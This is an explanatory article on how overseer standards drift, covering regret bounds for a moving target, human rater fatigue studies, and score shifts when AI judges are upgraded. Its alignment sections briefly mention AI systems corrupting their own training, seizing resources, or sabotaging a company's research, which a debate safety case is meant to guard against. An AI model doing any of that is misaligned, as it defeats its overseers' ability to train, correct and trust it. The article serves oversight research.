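# Drifting overseer standards: rater fatigue, changing AI judges and regret guarantees for a moving target

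## What is a drifting overseer, and why does a fixed benchmark fail?

Developers train AI systems partly on judgements of the systems' outputs. A judge scores an answer or picks the better of two, and a training procedure then adjusts the system to produce more answers of the kind the judge favoured. The judge, or overseer, can be one person, a group of paid raters, or a second AI model working from written instructions. Developers also use judges to evaluate a system after training and to decide whether a new version improves on the old one.

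A judge's scores only estimate the intended standard, which is the quality that the developer wants them to measure, such as accuracy or usefulness to the person asking. Assuming that the judge stays fixed may do little harm if it works for a week on one batch of answers, but the assumption is riskier over months. Raters tire or grow stricter, a company rewrites its rubric (the written grading instructions), or it swaps one AI judge for another. Judge drift is a change over time in how the judge would score the same item, and a drifting overseer is a judge whose scoring changes in this way. A system that keeps learning from such a judge has a moving target, so it is not obvious what doing well would mean.

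### The learning loop and static regret

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that deals with learners who must act while they learn. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, sets the subject out as a game over T rounds. In each round t:

1. the learner outputs a choice x_t from a set of allowed choices;
2. it pays a loss ℓ_t(x_t), a number that is higher the worse the choice was;
3. it receives some feedback about ℓ_t and updates before the next round.

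In oversight, the learner is the AI system together with its training procedure, the choice is an answer or a way of answering, and the judge's score determines the loss. There is no separate test after training, so mistakes made during training count in full. The theory applies even if future losses don't resemble past ones, or if an opponent picks them to make the learner fail.

Under such weak assumptions a learner's total loss means little by itself, since some sequences are hard for everybody. The usual remedy is to subtract the loss of a benchmark:

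Static regret = Σ ℓ_t(x_t) − min_u Σ ℓ_t(u), with both sums over t = 1, …, T.

The first sum is the learner's total loss. The second is the total loss of the best single fixed choice u, picked in hindsight with all the losses known. A learner does well by this measure if its static regret grows more slowly than T, because the average gap per round then shrinks towards zero.

Orabona motivates the fixed benchmark with a guessing game. In each of T rounds, an opponent picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared error. If the opponent draws every number independently from one distribution, the best strategy is to guess the mean every time, for an expected total loss of σ²T, where σ² is the variance. Because the distribution never changes, one fixed guess is the natural benchmark. Orabona then drops the assumption about how the numbers are generated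 but keeps the benchmark, warning that it may no longer be a good one for arbitrary sequences. Most of the book uses it because it is simpler to explain and still interesting in many settings.

The guarantees are still strong. A player who always guesses the average of the numbers so far (a strategy called follow-the-leader) has a static regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T after T rounds, whatever the opponent does. For 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 41.

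### The low-stakes setting

Guarantees of this type matter in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) separates the problem of finding a good training objective from the problem of making a system pursue it robustly, and proposes a setting in which mainly the first problem remains. A situation is low-stakes, in this sense, if no small number of decisions matters much. Only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. This excludes systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources. When the inputs change, the system may behave poorly for a while, but retraining corrects this before it does much harm.

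A situation can be low-stakes in this sense and still be unsafe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days of small steps. He argues that AI could still do great harm there if people could not understand the steps.

The formal version defines U_t(y) as the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and behaves as an aligned system would from then on. The stakes of one decision, ρ, bound how much U_t can differ between two possible outputs. The retraining delay, k, is the number of steps before a system trained on today's data can make decisions. The goal is a total utility over T steps that is within ρk√T of what an aligned model would achieve, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that constant, the average shortfall per step is ρk/√T. With ρ = 1 and k = 1, that is 0.01 after 10,000 steps and 0.001 after a million. With a delay of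 100 steps, the shortfall after 10,000 steps is 1, which is no better than the worst case. Christiano therefore calls the bound meaningful only when ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake.

His derivation, which he gives for k = 1, starts from a history in which an aligned model M*_t makes every decision, then replaces those decisions one at a time, from first to last, with those of the actual model M_t. The loss from each swap is U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t), the difference in U_t between the aligned and actual outputs at that step, given aligned behaviour afterwards. These losses add up exactly because the situation after the actual model's decision at step t is the starting point for step t + 1. The total shortfall is therefore a regret, the performance of the sequence of aligned models minus that of the sequence of actual ones.

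If the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where a learner could get stuck) and M* is fixed, then stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters slightly after each batch of data, has a proven regret bound of order ρk√T. Christiano acknowledges that neither condition holds. Neural network losses are not convex, but he answers that the relevant comparison is with the best model that training can find, and he thinks a similar bound is plausible for that comparison on heuristic grounds.

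The aligned model changes too, because Christiano defines M*_t as the aligned model that is competitive with M_t. He is not worried by this, since he writes that similar methods give bounds against "the best transformed model", which most naturally means that one fixed transformation turns each actual model into its aligned counterpart. He would also accept a bound against the single most competent aligned model at the end of training, though he expects that to be somewhat harder to prove.

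These replies seem reasonable for a comparison model that moves because the system becomes more capable. They do not cover an objective that itself moves, because the derivation assumes a perfect objective. Christiano leaves finding a good objective as the main difficulty, and a judge whose standard drifts is part of that difficulty.

A later use of the bound relies on the same assumption. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent will not sabotage work inside the company that runs it. Two AI systems debate an answer, a model that simulates human judgement decides who won, and the developer trains the systems on the result. After deployment, the developer retrains the models every k steps on the same reward function. This guards against the systems' behaviour slipping as their tasks change,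 but not against the judge's verdicts slipping. Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to cancel out over training and worry only about systematic ones, but an unwanted drift in the judge is systematic, since the verdicts after it lean the same way. They restrict the sketch to questions about AI research that involve no value judgements, where a standard can probably drift less than in matters of tone or style.

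### One change in 10,000 rounds

Suppose a system can give either brief or thorough answers. Over 10,000 rounds, the judge prefers brief answers for the first 6,000 and thorough ones for the last 4,000. The loss in each round is 0 if the system uses the style the judge prefers in that round and 1 otherwise.

| Learner | Losses in rounds 1–6,000 | Losses in rounds 6,001–10,000 | Total | Static regret |
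|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always brief | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Always thorough | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong 40% of the time throughout | 2,400 | 1,600 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Switches 500 rounds late | 0 | 500 | 500 | −3,500 |
| Switches on time | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4,000 |

The learner that always answers briefly is wrong in every one of the last 4,000 rounds, but its static regret is zero because no fixed choice does better. A learner with a steady error rate of 40% also has zero static regret, although it is still right in about 60% of those rounds. The learners that follow the judge have negative regret, so they do rank higher on this measure. But a guarantee of low static regret only means that regret won't be much above zero, and always answering briefly already achieves that.

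A learner that responds to evidence can end up with the same result. Follow-the-leader picks whichever style has the better record so far. At round 6,000, short answers have no losses and thorough ones have 6,000. Short answers would need 6,000 losses to erase that lead, which would take until round 12,000, after the run has ended.

The same problem appears in the guessing game, where the loss is smoother. Let the number be 0 for 6,000 rounds and 1 for the next 4,000. The best fixed guess is 0.4, with a total loss of 2,400. Follow-the-leader's total loss is about 2,401, so its static regret is below 1, well under the guaranteed bound of 41. Yet its guess has only reached 0.4 by the last round, and a player who switched from 0 to 1 after round 6,000 would have had no loss at all.

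Christiano's target with ρ = 1 and k = 1 permits a shortfall of order 100, but the always-brief learner falls 4,000 short of a model that follows the judge. A longer run does not help, because if the change always comes 60% of the way through, the shortfall is 0.4T, which outgrows any multiple of √T. Oddly, the same learner beats the model that is best at the end of training by 2,000. The judge prefers thorough answers by then, so that model is a thorough one and would have been wrong 6,000 times.

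*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives a similar example with a continuous range of choices. A choice x between −1 and 2 costs x² in the first half of the rounds and x² − 2x in the second, so the best choice is 0 at first and 1 later. The best fixed choice is ½, which is wrong in every round and costs T/4 more in total than switching would. If answer length were adjustable in this way, the benchmark would be a middling length that the judge never preferred.

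In *ANACONDA*, Kleine Buening and Saha (2022) study learners that see only which of two options won a comparison, a common form of human feedback. In their example, the preference flips halfway through the run. A learner that sticks to one option has bounded regret against any fixed benchmark, however long the run, but its regret against a benchmark that also flips grows in proportion to the run's length, T. They write that once preferences change over time, regret against a fixed benchmark "soon becomes meaningless". They instead use dynamic regret, which compares the learner with a sequence of choices that may change every round. The always-brief learner's dynamic regret is 4,000.

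### Four things that can move

The losses in the running example change at round 6,001, and nothing in the arithmetic depends on why. There are four candidates:

- The items. Users who used to ask for quick facts start asking for help with their tax returns, and a judge with the same standard as ever favours longer answers because the questions call for them.
- The system. An update makes its short answers vague, and the same judge marks them down.
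- The judge. A new group of raters takes over, or a new AI model, and happens to like detail.
- The intended standard. The developer comes to think that users are better off with explanations, and instructs the judge accordingly.

Research on data streams has terms for part of this problem. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) defines concept drift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs X and labels y. Virtual drift is a change in p(X), the distribution of the inputs, and can be detected without labels. Real drift is a change in p(y|X), the label a given input receives, and detecting it typically takes labelled data.

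In oversight, the input is a question together with its answer, and the label is the judge's score. New questions and a changed system both count as virtual drift, since each alters what reaches the judge. Judge drift is real drift, because the same question and answer get a different score. Cerqueira and colleagues note that their categories can overlap. Continuing training makes overlap likely, because a system that learns from a changed judge soon produces different answers, which changes the inputs too.

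This scheme does not include the intended standard. The stream contains only the judge's scores, and a change in what the developer wants does not affect those scores until somebody instructs the judge to match it. Regret has the same limitation because it is calculated from losses the judge assigns. If the intended standard favoured short answers all along, the learner that switched on time was wrong 4,000 times despite having no recorded losses, and the always-brief learner was right throughout. But if the change was a value revision, meaning a change in the standard that its holders have good reason to endorse, the learner that switched was right.

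### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Cerqueira and colleagues describe a drift by the points in the stream where it begins and ends. In a sudden drift the two points coincide, as in the running example, where a company replaces one AI judge with another overnight. In a gradual drift the old and new patterns coexist for a time, and a growing share of observations follows the new one. This happens when a team of raters moves to new guidelines a few members at a time. In an incremental drift a single standard changes continuously, with no distinct before and after, like that of a rater who becomes slightly stricter every week. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) reports that some researchers treat incremental drift as a variant of gradual drift. It also describes recurrent drift, where an earlier pattern returns after an interval, as with raters who are lenient every morning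 and strict every evening.

Researchers don't use the terms consistently. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), an overview, lists "concept shift" as another name for both sudden drift and real drift, so a reader has to check whether an author means the speed of a change or its kind.

The always-brief learner's static regret depends on how often the judge prefers thorough answers, not on when. Suppose the share of rounds in which the judge prefers thorough answers rises steadily from zero to 100% between rounds 5,000 and 7,000, instead of jumping all at once. The judge still prefers thorough answers about 4,000 times, and the learner's static regret is still zero. The figures are again 4,000 and zero if the judge prefers short answers for 600 rounds, then thorough ones for 400, and repeats this cycle ten times.

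These cases are very different for a learner that tries to keep up. With a jump, it has one abrupt change to detect. During the slow transition, no single round marks the change, and the judge's verdicts conflict with one another for about 2,000 rounds, so the learner cannot easily tell a new standard from noise. With alternation, the standard changes 19 times, and a learner that discards what it knew about short answers has to relearn it nine times.

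## How much do human raters' standards move, and how much of that is fatigue?

Human raters' standards do move, but usually only by small amounts in the settings where researchers have measured them best, which are mostly exams. Testing organisations employ people to score thousands of essays, recorded answers and live performances, and some mix in items with known scores to check the raters' accuracy. There is fairly good evidence that long hours make raters less accurate, but much weaker evidence that tiredness makes them stricter or more lenient.

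Fatigue builds up over hours and should lift after a rest, so any drift it causes should recur. A rater's standards can also shift over weeks, and rest would not reverse that change. Huang (2023), in *Modeling Rating Order Effects Under Item Response Theory Models for Rater-Mediated Assessments*, points out that researchers usually look for drift between sessions on different days and treat each rater as constant within a session. That approach cannot detect a rater whose standards slip every afternoon, and a study of a single day cannot show what happens over a month.

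### Severity, accuracy and consistency

A rater's severity, accuracy and consistency can all change. Severity is how strict the rater is overall, regardless of the quality of the items. Accuracy is how close the rater's scores are to reference scores, usually set in advance by experts. Consistency is how steadily the rater applies a standard, whatever that standard is. Suppose experts have agreed on scores for four essays, and two raters then score them.

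| | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C | Essay D | Average error | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Strict rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Erratic rater | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The average error keeps the plus and minus signs, so it measures severity. The average size of the error ignores the signs and measures accuracy, and the two raters are equally accurate by this measure. But the strict rater always scores one point too low, so adding a point to every score would correct the errors completely. The erratic rater's errors vary, so no fixed adjustment would correct them.

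The difference also matters if the raters only have to say which of two essays is better. The strict rater puts all six pairs in the right order, while the erratic rater gets two wrong, A against B and C against D.

Real raters can also change in one respect but not another. Davis (2014), in *Rater expertise in a second language speaking assessment*, studied experienced teachers who scored spoken English. Before they had any training or had seen the rubric, their severity and internal consistency were already typical of language tests in actual use. Davis suggests that the example responses in the first session may have been enough for them to apply the scale. Training brought the raters closer to one another and to the reference scores but had little effect on their severity. Further experience after training changed their scoring little.

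### Fatigue over a working day

The most direct experiment on fatigue used the speaking section of the TOEFL iBT, a test of English as a foreign language. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters under four conditions that differed in shift length (total scoring time in a day) and session length (time spent continuously on one task). The raters scored about 14,000 audio responses to four speaking tasks. Of these, 5,446 had reference scores, so the researchers could measure accuracy directly instead of inferring it from agreement between raters.

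Raters on shorter shifts or in shorter sessions were on average more productive, accurate and consistent. Accuracy and consistency were best with a six-hour shift split into three two-hour sessions. The abstract reports high overall accuracy and ranks the shift conditions without giving effect sizes, so it is evidence for the direction of the effect but not its size.

Ling and colleagues also surveyed the raters afterwards. According to Huang, most reported low confidence in their scoring and lapses of concentration later in the session. Huang concludes from the experiment that a candidate's score depends on their place in the queue. Late scores do contain more error, but they are not necessarily lower. If tired raters make more mistakes in both directions, a late candidate is as likely to gain as to lose. Raters would become more severe or more lenient overall only if their errors leaned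 one way.

### Identical performances, early and late

Clinical exams offer a better test of severity. In an objective structured clinical exam, medical students move through a series of stations, and at each one an examiner watches them carry out a task and scores it. Researchers have looked for trends in these scores over the course of an exam, and Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, review three such studies, which disagree:

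- McLaughlin and colleagues found that scores rose by 0.88% per station, or 8.8% over a ten-station exam.
- Hope and Cameron found that scores fell, by 3.27% between the first and last groups of students.
- A study of nurses seeking to practise in Ontario found no general trend. Scores fell at one of its 12 stations, perhaps because of a single examiner.

None of these studies could establish whether the examiners had changed. With live candidates, late scores can also differ from early ones because students get better as they go round the stations, or because the actors who play the patients alter their behaviour.

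Yeates and colleagues ruled out the second possibility by using recorded performances. Because the recordings were identical at every viewing, a gap between early and late scores could not come from the students. The data came from a third-year exam at Keele University in which 38 examiners scored recordings of students in between live candidates. Every examiner at a station scored the same recordings, but some saw a given recording among their first eight performances and others saw it later, up to the seventeenth. The design also varied which recordings came early, and the reanalysis adjusted for each examiner's strictness and each performance's quality.

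The recordings averaged 19.9 points when examiners saw them early and 18.6 when they saw them late, on a scale from 6 to 27. Yeates and colleagues call this difference of 1.3 points, or 0.35 standard deviations, small. But it could have turned a pass into a fail, or the reverse, in 23.7% of the exam's performances.

Yeates and colleagues describe the result for the recordings as somewhat tentative because, across all the exam scores, including those of live students, they found a decline of only 0.06 points per position, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). But the two results may be closer than they look. If early and late recordings were about eight positions apart, a decline of 0.06 per position would come to half a point in the same direction, and the margin of error around it would reach about one point.

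Another weakness is that the examiners knew when they were watching a recording. This may have made them more attentive, but Yeates and colleagues doubt that it would affect early and late recordings differently.

The same data allowed a test for contrast effects, where an examiner marks a performance down because a good one came just before it. Earlier experiments using workplace assessments had typically found moderate contrast effects (d = 0.6). In the Keele exam, recordings averaged 19.5 after stronger performances and 18.9 after weaker ones. This difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction to a contrast effect. The preceding performances may not have varied enough to produce one.

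If the examiners did become stricter, fatigue may not be the reason. Yeates and colleagues mention it as one possible cause, but they also note that examiners can be reluctant to fail a student when they feel unsure. After watching more students, an examiner may have the confidence to give a low score. In that case, the drift would bring scores closer to the intended standard. The experiment shows that the change was probably in the examiners, but not whether it came from fatigue or confidence.

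### Falling agreement over ten weeks

Raters' standards appear much less stable in a project to label text for AI systems. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes how three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. All three were native speakers of Setswana, a language spoken mainly in South Africa and Botswana. After a short training round, they worked through seven batches of 500 tweets between mid-March and late May.

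The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from random labelling. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

Over the same period, the annotators increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training round to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two of the three annotators, whose runs of five or more also became more common from the fifth batch onward. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot.

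But careful annotators also produce runs, because consecutive tweets sometimes deserve the same label. If tweets arrived in random order with the label shares of the final dataset (15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral), the average run would be about 1.6 tweets long. The later runs are only slightly longer, and a batch with a more lopsided mix of tweets could explain some of the difference.

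Faster labelling is a poor explanation for the falling agreement. The annotators sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and their pace had already levelled off when agreement dropped. Agreement barely varied with the length of a tweet or with whether software ranked Setswana as its most likely language. These are crude measures of difficulty, but they give some reason to doubt that harder tweets caused the drop. The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last annotators' labels for the same tweet.

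| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases in a similar way. Drifting standards could explain why agreement is lower when labels are a day apart than when they are an hour apart. But more than half of the total drop in agreement (0.18 out of 0.33) appears as soon as the gap exceeds one minute, and standards are unlikely to move that fast. Annotators could not see each other's labels, but three students who label a tweet within the same minute may be sitting together and discussing it.

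The average time gap also grew, from under a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh, which ran into the end of the semester. With three annotators from one university, there is no good way to separate the effects of coursework, tiredness and the passage of time.

The decline in agreement also doesn't show whether anyone became stricter or more lenient. Relabelling some of the early tweets at the end, as a counterpart to the filmed performances, would have helped to show whose standard had moved. Abdulmumin and colleagues expect that the same tweets would get higher agreement under better scheduling, but they have not yet tested this.

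### Large scoring programmes

Much larger studies have found little movement. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) examines 1,329 raters who scored short written answers for a US school testing programme in 2017. The software mixed answers that experts had already scored in with ordinary ones, and the raters gave 644,670 scores to these pre-scored answers. On a scale from 0 to 2, the raters' scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.163 points on each rater's first day. After that, the average changed by less than 0.001 points a day, which adds up to less than 0.016 points over 16 days.

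Not all raters followed this flat average, and their accuracy varied considerably from day to day and from response to response. Stable differences between raters accounted for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy, while differences between responses accounted for 22%.

Raters on the evening shift were slightly less accurate than those on the day shift, by 0.012 points. Time spent scoring cannot explain this, because the evening shift was shorter (3.75 hours, compared with 6.5). *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* attributes the gap to evening raters getting less uninterrupted practice, and adds that some may have been tired because scoring was their second job. If so, hours spent scoring would not account for all of their fatigue.

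The flat trend does not rule out drift in severity, because the study measured the size of the errors but not their direction. A workforce that moved from slightly too lenient to too strict by the same amount would look stable. The raters also worked under close supervision. To qualify, they had to match the experts on at least 70% of a set of ten answers. After that, about 5% of the answers they scored already had a known score, two raters independently scored 15% of the answers, and supervisors reviewed individual raters' work and gave them feedback. Raters without such checks might drift more.

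Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises research by Palermo, Bunch and Ridge on whether raters became stricter or more lenient over three consecutive rounds of a US multi-state testing programme, from 2016 to 2018. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, and the scoring of short English answers became slightly stricter. Essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The researchers calculated that these shifts changed students' final scores by less than one scaled point in total, on tests whose score ranges were 432 to 582 points wide. That is less than a quarter of one per cent of the range.

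That is reassuring for the students, but less so for a developer who trains an AI system on raw ratings. Drift towards strictness on one trait and leniency on another can partly cancel out in a total score, but a system that learns from ratings of a single trait, such as clarity, would be exposed to all of the drift on that trait. Both studies also come from the staff of Measurement Incorporated, a test-scoring company, so independent replications would be useful.

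### Calibration and forgetting

Testing organisations try to keep standards steady through calibration, in which raters score essays with known scores to show that they can apply the rubric accurately. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, investigated how often raters need calibration for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. They had 46 experienced raters score up to 630 essays each.

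Calibration on the first day influenced scoring for at least three scoring days. Wendler and colleagues conclude that daily calibration may be unnecessary and that calibrating less often is unlikely to reduce accuracy. They caution that the essays may not have had the mix of scores raters normally see, and that the results may depend on the type of essay question. Three days is also short compared with a labelling project that lasts months.

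*Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?* (Finn, Wendler and colleagues, 2018) found that GRE raters were less accurate in operational scoring the more days they had gone without scoring, and discusses this in terms of how people retain knowledge and skills. If forgetting is the cause, a break of an hour lets a tired rater recover, but a break of several weeks lets the rater forget the standard. Recalibrating raters after a long absence would then make sense, even if testing them every morning achieves little.

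Calibration tests can also help an organisation choose its raters. In the 2022 study of school tests, raters who matched the experts more often while qualifying were slightly more accurate afterwards. Some raters had missed an expert's score by two points, the largest possible error on that scale, before passing with another set of answers. Their later errors averaged 0.02 points more than their peers'. Experience, education and a current teaching job made no difference to accuracy.

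### From essay scores to preference labels

None of these studies asked people to compare two answers from an AI system, and some of the findings should carry over to that task better than others.

A uniform change in severity should matter less. If a rater takes a point off everything, both answers in a pair lose a point and the same one still wins. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of preference data, has this property because the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. So the 1.3-point fall in the filmed exams would have no effect on comparisons if it applied equally to every performance. It would carry over in full to a system trained on absolute scores, or to a rule that passes every answer above a fixed mark.

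Loss of accuracy does affect comparisons. Suppose that attentive raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time, and that towards the end of a long session they make one judgement in five at random. They then choose the better answer 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% of the time. Most labels would still favour the better answer, but a learner would need more of them to be equally sure which answer is better.

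Fatigue of this kind is also fairly easy to manage, because it comes and goes every day. A developer comparing two systems can shuffle their answers so that tired raters judge both about equally often. Drift over months is more difficult, because the system usually changes over the same months, and a fall in its scores could mean either that the system got worse or that the raters got stricter.

The more serious risk is that a rater's condition changes their preferences. Tired raters might favour shorter answers, for example, because these take less effort to read. This would bias their labels towards shorter answers, and collecting more labels would not average out the bias.

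In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters' comparisons train a reward model, whose scores then train the AI system. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesises that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and unconditionally, and that delay practical advice. The strain could come from distressing prompts about abuse or self-harm, or from other work such as safety labelling. Raters who share an employer and a workload might shift together, in which case checking whether they agree with one another would not reveal the problem.

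They work out how such a shift could spread. Let f be the share of labels that raters produce under strain, and δ the change in their probability of preferring a validating answer. The average shift in the data is fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50% preference becomes 53%. A reward model that fits this exactly will score the validating answer log(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12 higher than the other answer. In the ideal case, training the AI system on that reward multiplies the odds of the validating answer over the other by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the system close to its starting point. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

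Hiring more raters would not remove this shift, even if they all judged independently. Correlation between raters also makes the shift harder to measure. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

All these inputs are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured an effect. They acknowledge that the evidence for strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little direct evidence about people who rank answers. The most direct of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for answers that validate the user grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing it would take records of individual raters that companies do not publish. Their planned pilot study would instead compare answers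 from three training stages of one open model to see whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. Even a positive result would not show that the raters' condition caused any difference between the stages.

The level of supervision may matter as much as the type of judgement. Large testing programmes showed almost no overall change over weeks, while agreement in the small sentiment project fell by about a third in ten weeks. They also differ in task, size and measure of quality, so supervision may explain only part of the gap. Most checks in school testing depend on answers with known scores, which are hard to produce for preference labels when reasonable people disagree about which answer is better.

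The design of the filmed exam would still work in that situation, because it needs no correct answer. A developer could show raters the same pairs of answers in the first and last hours of a shift, and again some weeks later, then compare how often they choose the longer or more sympathetic one. A consistent difference between the hours would suggest an effect of the working day, such as fatigue, while a difference that remains after rest would suggest a slower drift.

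## What changes when a rubric is rewritten or one AI judge replaces another?

AI judges don't tire, so if the developer keeps the same model and instructions, a judge's standard stays the same apart from random variation between runs. The standard therefore changes mostly in jumps, when somebody installs a newer model or rewrites the rubric. These jumps can be much larger than the drift in well-supervised human raters' standards.

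Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI judges score 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges included five pairs, each with an older and a newer model from the same company. The two models in every pair differed in severity, by up to 133 points. If a school changed judges between two year groups, its results could fall by that much even if the students wrote equally well.

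Correlation with human scores, the usual check on a judge, would have missed most of this. All 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart.

A newer or larger judge isn't reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges of different sizes and successive releases of MiniMax's models on four datasets. Only the step from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion-parameter model gave a robust improvement.

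### Origin, order and resolution

An average shift of 133 points may be easy to correct or impossible to correct, depending on what changed inside the judge. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish the possibilities with a simple model of how a judge arrives at a score:

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here x is the item, such as a research proposal, and z(x) is the judge's assessment of it on each criterion, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts. The offset b makes the judge more lenient or stricter on every item. The response curve g turns the result into the score the judge reports, and a higher input always gives a higher score. A new judge can differ from the old one in w, b or g.

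| Failure | What changes | Effect on scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The offset b | Scores rise or fall together, and the order stays the same | Recalibrate |
| Order | The balance of the weights w | Some pairs of items swap places | Rescore the items, or keep the old judge |
| Resolution | The curve g becomes nearly flat | Items of different quality get the same score | Withhold the new judge |

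To recalibrate, a developer has both judges score some of the same items, works out a rule for converting old scores into new ones, and applies it to the remaining items. This takes little work, but it can't correct for differences in how the judges rank items. For example, if the old judge gives soundness a weight of 0.75 and novelty a weight of 0.25, and the new judge does the opposite, they can rank the same items differently.

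| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

The new judge ranks B above A, but any rule that gives higher new scores to higher old ones keeps A ahead. Such rules include adding a constant to the old scores or multiplying them by a positive number. Reversing the scale would match the new judge on this pair but not on most others. For example, it would rank a proposal that scored 9 on both criteria below A and B, although both judges rank it first.

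A more complicated rule for converting old scores to new ones doesn't help. The old judge gives 7 both to A and to a proposal with 6 for soundness and 10 for novelty, but the new judge gives A 5 and the other proposal 9. No rule can turn the same 7 into both a 5 and a 9. The old score doesn't distinguish the two proposals, so the new judge has to read them.

Zhang and Yang prove a general version of this. If the items are varied enough, an order-preserving conversion exists only when the new weights are the old ones multiplied by a single positive number, so the criteria keep their relative importance.

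The distinction also matters for training. An origin change, like a change in a human rater's severity, does not affect comparisons between two answers. An order change reverses some comparisons and so rewards a system for different behaviour. A resolution failure turns most comparisons into ties, which leaves a system with almost nothing to learn from.

### Three upgrades on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang tested three upgrades that a developer might make: Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, Gemma 3 to 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. All six are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the researchers could fix the exact version of each. The version of a hosted model is less certain because its provider can change the model without notice.

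The judges scored 348 proposals based on machine learning conference submissions from 2022 to 2026, for which human reviewers had rated soundness and identified flaws. Forty-eight of the proposals, called anchors, were used to check each new judge. Twelve anchors were clean, 12 were flawed and 24 were chosen without regard to flaws. Zhang and Yang fixed the prompts, code and analysis before collecting the scores for each stage, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis after seeing the data. They logged 17 later amendments.

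The table gives average shifts, measured in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. Separation is the gap between the clean and flawed anchors' scores, relative to the spread within each group.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on the other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
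| Separation of clean and flawed | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. Qwen is a clear counterexample. For Gemma, the result on the anchors is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and the uncertainty range on the other proposals includes zero.

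Qwen comes closest to a pure change of origin. A conversion rule that Zhang and Yang fitted to 80 randomly chosen proposals typically removed about 80% of the average gap between the versions. A similar rule accounted for less than 8% of the variation in the gap between proposals, which they take as a sign that individual proposals moved in ways no overall correction can capture. For Qwen, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the gap for an individual proposal was mostly unrepeatable on a second scoring pass (r = 0.25) and no rule can predict random noise.

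Gemma's gaps were much more repeatable (r = 0.81). Although its average shift was small, the new judge was stricter by 0.80 SD on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest and more lenient by 0.43 SD on the third they rated highest. Because these shifts go in opposite directions, adjusting for overall severity cannot correct both.

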